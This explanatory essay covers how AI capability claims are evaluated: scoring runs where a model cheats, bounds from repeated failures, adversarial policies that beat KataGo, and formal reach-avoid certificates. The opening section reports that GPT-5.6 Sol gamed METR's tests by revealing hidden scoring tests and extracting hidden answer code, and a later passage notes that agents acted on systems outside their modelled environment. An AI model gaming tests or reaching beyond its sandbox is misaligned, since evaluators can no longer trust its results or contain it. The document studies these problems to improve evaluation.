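To count successes, evaluators must decide which runs reached the goal. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that it cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

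The estimate of its 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

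The rows differ over the goal more than over the model. A run that extracts the answer succeeds if the goal is a submission that passes the tests, but fails if the goal is to solve the problem by permitted means. A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure, because a program written only to pass the tests may not work outside them. The same runs matter to someone worried about what the model could break into, because they show that it can find and exploit faults in its surroundings, even though they don't show that it can write the software.

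Leaving out the cheating runs resembles Harding and Sharadin's proposal to discard outputs that weren't attempts at the task, and it seems the natural way to measure how well the model does without cheating. But it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Counting the runs as failures avoids this gap but probably underestimates the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks if it hadn't found a shortcut.

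METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It might therefore be better to repeat the tests with clearer rules and the known faults fixed, and then count honest successes. This would take more work than rescoring old runs, and evaluators would still have to detect any remaining cheating.

### What failures show

Suppose a model fails in all of n independent attempts. If its chance of success were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. We can reject any p for which this probability is below 5 per cent, so the largest value that remains is

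*1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.*

| Failures in a row | Chance of success could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The interval for 3 successes in 10 allowed a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end. Here the whole 5 per cent is at the upper end, because with no successes the lower limit is zero.

Ten failures are weak evidence that someone who can keep trying will not succeed. They are compatible with a 26 per cent chance of success per attempt, which would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success in ten more attempts. We would need about 585 failures in a row to show that ten more attempts had at most a 5 per cent chance of producing a success.

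The same calculation applies to the evaluations that METR's researchers scored. If they had judged ten independent designs, the chance that a new one would be useful could still be as high as 26 per cent; with a hundred, it could be at most 3 per cent. The conclusion would cover only models that received the same instructions and whose designs had to satisfy the same people.

The bound applies to one task with one elicitation, but denying an ability means claiming that no elicitation in the class works. Evaluators can't try every prompt, so they have to argue that the ones they tried were about as good as any in the class. More failures with a bad prompt would not strengthen that argument.

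The meaning of a claim of inability also depends on the tasks. If "the model can do these tasks" requires success on every one, a single hard task can make it false even if the model does all the others perfectly. People who say that a model can't carry out cyberattacks usually mean something much stronger, that no elicitation method gives it a reasonable chance of success at any of the tasks, so they need evidence about the easiest attacks as well as the hardest.

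Cooling Tower, AISI's second network, simulates an attack on operational technology, the equipment that controls physical machinery. When the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came before the equipment. If a model can't get through the first part of a task, we learn nothing about its ability on the second. To test that, one would have to start the model beyond the obstacle. A month later, the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower three times, which shows how quickly a claim about "Mythos Preview" can go out of date, though it doesn't prove that the first checkpoint had the ability all along.

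Failures are more informative when we know how the model failed. A model that reaches step 30 of 32 in most attempts might need only a small change to succeed. Inability is a much more plausible explanation if the model always stops at step 3, even with ten times the budget and a better scaffold. In AISI's tests, the average number of completed steps was still rising when models reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a model that never completed every step within that limit could do so with a larger budget.

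Evaluators also use evidence from outside the test. METR trusted none of its three horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still concluded that the model wouldn't make fully automated AI research possible. It relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, which suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors. This is reasonable, but it depends on new models staying close to the trend. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend.

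## Whether a trained policy's ability survives an opponent or a change of conditions

A success rate measures how well a policy performs under the test's conditions. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so even ten successes in ten attempts would be weak evidence that an agent could succeed on an actively defended network. Researchers have studied this problem closely in the board game Go, where the best programs play far better than any human and facing an opponent is part of the task.

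### How a weak opponent beat KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a board and capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, for the sole purpose of beating KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack didn't use its internal weights, and KataGo's policy stayed fixed throughout. The adversary's training differed from KataGo's in three ways:

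- The adversary played against KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves.
- When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
- It started against early, weak versions of KataGo, then faced later ones, and finally faced versions that searched more.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when passing could change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

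They repeated the training against the repaired version and got a very different adversary, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation. This one leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. The attack also works against KataGo without the added rule:

| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
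| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. More search helps, but searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so it isn't a practical defence.

The adversary loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. KataGo's estimates of its own chance of winning give little warning of defeat, typically staying above 99 per cent for most of the game and often until one move before it loses the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

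### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, reports that a KataGo network from May 2023 beat the original adversary in 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games without using search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same network, this time searching 4,096 positions.

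*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later networks and added two more. In the first, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The second was a new program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The researchers tried this because KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and its developer suspected that it had learned a local rule that fails for large groups. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

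| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, against a different attack | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same, against a cheaper adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

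In the second row, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. All the other adversaries used variants of the ring attack. The variants look similar to humans, who find them no harder to defend against, but a program that had learned to stop one could still lose to another.

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the adversary in the first row won only 27 per cent of its games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. The adversary in the fifth row won only 4 per cent when the program searched 4,096 positions instead of 512. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. In their nine rounds, though, finding the attacks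 took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) later built a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, this reduced the attack's probability of success from 70 to 24 per cent. This is progress against recorded attacks, but the defences in the table also worked against old attacks and failed against new ones. The KataGo project has since released a transformer network, which misreads complicated fights less often, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. Better play in general is weak evidence of resistance to the ring attack, because the attack beat KataGo even when the program was searching enough to play at a superhuman level.

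The cause of the weakness is still unclear. Since changing the network didn't remove it, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against opponents that reason as it does. But Ju and colleagues trained their full-size Go networks on a million human games, and the purely convolutional one was still vulnerable. So self-play is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although large rings may be just as rare in human games as in self-play.

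### Usual opponents and all opponents

We can state what the Go experiments show by separating three claims. Let W(π, o) be the probability that policy π beats opponent o:

1. The average of W(π, o) over the usual opponents is at least p.
2. For every opponent o, W(π, o) is at least p.
3. There is a strategy σ such that, for every opponent o, W(σ, o) is at least p.

KataGo satisfies the first claim for a very high p if its usual opponents are human players. One adversary is enough to refute the second claim for any p above 0.03, at least when KataGo searches 4,096 positions. The third claim is about whether a player can force a win, which doesn't depend on KataGo's policy. If the rules forbid repeated positions and ties, Go is finite and has no draws, so one of the two colours has a strategy that always wins, though nobody knows what it is. KataGo can therefore lose while playing the colour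 that has this strategy. Amateurs can beat the adversary that defeats KataGo, so beating it doesn't require perfect play.

The defences satisfy a fourth claim that is easy to confuse with the third. For each known attack, some further training produces a policy that resists it. That policy may be different for each attack, but users need one policy that resists all attacks, including those nobody has found yet.

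Playing more games against ordinary opponents is a slow way to discover such a weakness. Suppose one opponent in 10,000 uses the ring attack and always wins, while KataGo wins every other game. Its average win rate is 99.99 per cent, and there is a 90 per cent chance that it won't meet an attacker in 1,000 games. Even if we eliminated sampling error and knew the average exactly, we wouldn't know how KataGo does against the worst opponent.

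The same difference exists in the robot example. If a caretaker holds the door shut against every push, the robot could still jump, but a robot trained at an unguarded door might only push, and then it would never get in.

We can judge a policy against a class of opponents that matches the threat, broader than the usual opponents but narrower than all possible ones. Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring how much computation it takes to train an adversary that wins. A developer could then claim that a program beats every opponent trained with less than a given amount of computation. This claim would be more useful than average performance to someone who expects attacks, but it is hard to verify because a better training method could later produce a winning adversary with less computation.

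### Other games and altered conditions

Wang and colleagues admit that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they mention methods that train against many opponents as possible alternatives to self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested policies from several of these methods in the fighting game Street Fighter. The policies were generally harder to exploit than one trained on the single-player game, but each eventually lost more than half the time to a program trained against it.

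Results from a small version of the bluffing game Liar's Poker are more encouraging. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained opponents to exploit an agent at different stages of its learning. The opponents won about one point per round against an early version and less against later ones, so the agent became harder to exploit as it practised. These results only show that the agent was at least this exploitable, since a stronger opponent might have won more. Each opponent had a million steps of training.

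In cooperative games, requiring success with every possible partner would make little sense. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that in a coin-collecting game, an adversarial partner refuses to collect coins, so every policy scores zero and the result doesn't distinguish good policies from bad ones. The paper instead looks for partners that play sensibly but still make a policy fail. In the cooking game Overcooked, it found a policy that relied on both players moving around each other clockwise. That policy and a partner with a different habit could block each other's way.

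Conditions can also change without a new opponent. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies an adversary that removes some of an agent's actions. In a small poker game, training with randomly missing actions reduced the agent's loss from 2.45 to 1.82, but a second defence based on random removal didn't help. An agent that copes with random faults may therefore still fail when someone removes the actions it needs most.

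*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster way to look for such failures than training an opponent. The method searches directly for game settings in which a policy does badly, and it doesn't depend on how the policy works inside. But a search that finds no weaknesses can't show that the policy has none.

### A proof that a policy reaches its goal

To rule out weaknesses, we need a proof. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, give a way to prove that a policy reaches a target with probability at least p without first entering an unsafe state. The proof uses a function V that assigns a number to every state, with higher numbers for more dangerous states. For p below 1, V has to meet four conditions:

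1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 in every starting state.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
4. For some fixed ε > 0, from every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after the next move is lower by at least ε.

Such a function is a certificate for the policy. Žikelić and colleagues call it a reach-avoid supermartingale, after the mathematical term for a random quantity that never rises on average.

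To see why the conditions are enough, we can follow a run until it reaches either the target or a state where V is at least 1/(1 − p). Until then, V falls by at least ε per move on average. Since V can't fall below zero, the run reaches one or the other with probability 1.

Let q be the probability that the run ends because V became too high. When that happens, V is at least 1/(1 − p), so the expected value of V at the end is at least q/(1 − p). V started at no more than 1 and never rose on average, so q/(1 − p) is at most 1, and q is at most 1 − p. The run therefore reaches the target with probability at least p. It can't have passed through an unsafe state on the way, because V would have been too high there and the run would have ended.

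For example, suppose the robot jumps at once, and we want to prove that it gets in with probability at least 0.89. The limit 1/(1 − p) is about 9.09, so we can set V to 0 inside, 1 outside and 9.5 in the pit. After a jump, the expected value of V is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 9.5 = 0.95, which is below 1, so all the conditions hold. If we tried to prove a probability of 0.95, V would have to be at least 20 in the pit, and its expected value after a jump would be at least 2, so no certificate exists. The claim is false, because the jump succeeds with probability 0.9.

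The method also works for runs with many steps. For example, suppose a robot keeps pushing the door whose chance of opening starts at 1/2 and halves with each push. To prove that the robot gets in with probability at least 2/3, we need a limit of 3 pushes.

| Failed pushes so far | V | Chance that the next push works | Expected V after the next push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 1.99 | 1/4 | 1.98 |
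| 2 | 2.64 | 1/8 | 2.63 |
| 3 or more | 3.01 | | |

V is 0 inside the room, and we can set it to any value above 3 in the pit. V rises with each failed push but falls on average, because a successful push brings it to 0. After three failures V is above the limit, so the fourth condition no longer applies, and we count the run as lost in the proof. The true chance of success is about 0.71, slightly higher than the certificate guarantees.

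### How large a system the proofs can handle

For the robot, we can find V by hand. For larger systems, Žikelić and colleagues represent both the policy and V as neural networks and train them in a loop:

1. A learner adjusts the two networks so that V comes closer to meeting the conditions.
2. A verifier checks whether V really meets them in every state.
3. If the check fails, the learner receives the states where it failed and tries again.

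The verifier can't check infinitely many states, so it checks points on a grid. At each point, it requires V to fall by somewhat more than necessary. The extra margin depends on the grid spacing and on how fast V, the policy and the environment can change between nearby states. If the stricter condition holds at all the grid points, the original condition holds everywhere between them.

The researchers tested three simulated tasks, using networks with two hidden layers and a three-hour limit. In the last two columns, the policy had trained only briefly before the loop began.

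| Task | Highest probability proved, after longer training | Briefly trained policy, left fixed | Briefly trained policy, adjusted in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system in two dimensions | 93.3% | no proof | 96.7% |
| Balancing a pendulum | 92.1% | no proof | no proof |
| Avoiding two obstacles | 90.4% | no proof | 80.9% |

The middle column matters most to someone who has a finished network and wants to know what it can do. Žikelić and colleagues could prove nothing about any of the three fixed policies within the time limit. The policies may still have the ability, because the search for a certificate can fail even when one exists. But the result suggests that designers who want proofs should train the policy and the certificate together. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) uses the same loop and derives a tighter bound on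 the probability from the same kind of function.

The grid limits the method to small systems. With 100 grid points per dimension, two dimensions need 10,000 points, but ten dimensions need 10²⁰.

The proof also assumes that the states lie in a bounded region and that the environment follows a known rule under which similar states and actions lead to similar results. The probabilities of random disturbances must be known too, and the policy must see the full state. If the real pendulum is heavier than the modelled one, the certificate may not apply to it. One could require V to decrease for every set of disturbance probabilities in a range, as in robust decision processes, but this makes a certificate harder to find.

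Such a certificate wouldn't have protected KataGo either, because it covers random disturbances rather than an opponent. To cover an opponent, V would have to fall no matter which move the opponent chose, in a game with about 10¹⁷² possible states.

### From an abstract plan to a detailed one

Proofs are easier in simplified models, so we could prove that a plan works in one and then carry it out in a more detailed model. Banihashemi and colleagues ask when this is valid. In their tyre example, the simplified model has a single action, "drive to the next stop and try to fix any flat tyre". In the detailed model, the driver first drives, then checks the tyre, and fixes it if it is flat and there is a spare.

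A refinement mapping connects the two models. It translates each abstract action into a detailed program, each abstract outcome into the ways the program can end, and each abstract fact into a condition in the detailed model. Banihashemi and colleagues then prove that a strong plan in the abstract model has a refinement that is a strong plan in the detailed one, provided that two requirements hold:

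- The models match. In corresponding situations, an abstract action can have a certain outcome if and only if the detailed program can finish with that outcome, and the same abstract facts hold afterwards.
- The agent can always carry an abstract action through. Whenever the detailed program could possibly finish, the agent has a strategy that makes it finish, however the environment responds.

The agent can meet the second requirement without controlling the outcome. The driver can always complete the steps of driving, checking and fixing where possible, even though the tyre may still go flat. Each completed action leads to one of the outcomes in the abstract model, and the abstract plan specifies what to do after each outcome. The agent can therefore replace every abstract action with its detailed strategy and continue until it reaches the goal.

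The robot without a ramp shows why the second requirement is necessary. Suppose the abstract model has an action "go through the door" that always puts the robot inside. The detailed program for it is "push until the door opens, then go in". The models match, because the robot is inside whenever this program finishes. In the abstract model, one action guarantees that the robot gets inside. The detailed model gives no such guarantee, because the door may never open, in which case the program never finishes.

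We could repair the model by changing the program to "push up to three times, and go in if the door opens". This program always finishes, but the robot may end up inside or still outside. Including both outcomes in the abstract model makes the two models match again, but the robot can then no longer guarantee in the abstract model that it gets inside.

The first requirement is enough for weak plans, which need only a helpful environment. If that requirement is met, every weak plan in the abstract model has a refinement that could succeed. The theorem about strong plans concerns guarantees against every response, so we can't use it to transfer a probability of success such as 0.9 from one model to the other.

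### Agents that use software tools

A language model that works on a computer seems a natural case for this theorem. Its developers might describe its work with abstract actions such as "find the fault", "edit the file" and "run the tests", each of which takes many commands. But several of the theorem's assumptions fail for such an agent:

- The agent can't always carry an action through. A website may be down, a program may wait for a password that the agent doesn't have, or the agent may use up its token budget halfway.
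- Nobody has a detailed model that lists every possible response of the tools, so nobody can show that the abstract model matches it. A command that should have two outcomes, success and an error message, might also delete a file.
- Banihashemi and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state, but a language model sees only what its tools return. If a test program reports success by mistake, the agent may stop too early.

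Even if all these assumptions held, the theorem would guarantee only that a suitable detailed strategy exists, and the model's policy might not follow it. A language model may choose a sensible abstract plan and then mistype a command, just as KataGo can lose a game that a better player would have won.

Certificates like those Žikelić and colleagues use would be equally hard to apply, because they require similar states to lead to similar results. On a computer, one wrong character in a command can make it delete the files in a folder instead of listing them.

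The theory is still useful for smaller parts of such a system. A developer could write a tool that always finishes within a minute and returns one of three results, then prove that any plan using only this tool can continue after each result. A time limit guarantees that an action will end, but the abstract plan must then cover the case where time runs out.

### Actions the model leaves out

These errors make an agent look more able than it is, because the model leaves out something the environment might do. If a model leaves out something the agent can do, the agent looks less able than it is. Suppose the room has an open window, but the model lists only pushing and jumping as actions. The backward calculation for enforceable goals would correctly find that the robot can't guarantee getting in with those two actions, even though the real robot could climb through the window.

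This mistake is fairly harmless if we want the robot inside, since at worst it will do better than expected, but it is dangerous if we locked the room to keep the robot out. A proof that no strategy opens the door doesn't rule out getting in through the window, and checking the proof more carefully wouldn't reveal this. In 2026, AI agents under test acted on systems outside the environment their evaluators had modelled.

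The theorem about abstract plans doesn't help here, because it only covers detailed runs made up of abstract actions. If the agent can reach a goal with those actions, it can also reach it in the detailed model. But if it can't, it might still reach the goal through a sequence of detailed steps that doesn't correspond to any abstract action. For example, a model that describes an agent's work as "edit the file" and "run the tests" can't represent an edit that changes how the tests work.

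We can show that an agent can do something by describing one strategy that works, even if our list of its possible actions is incomplete, but we need a complete list to show that it can't. An engineer may be able to provide one for a robot with two motors. An agent that can write and run its own programs can do whatever those programs can do, so it is usually more realistic to limit what the computer allows than to list what the agent might try.
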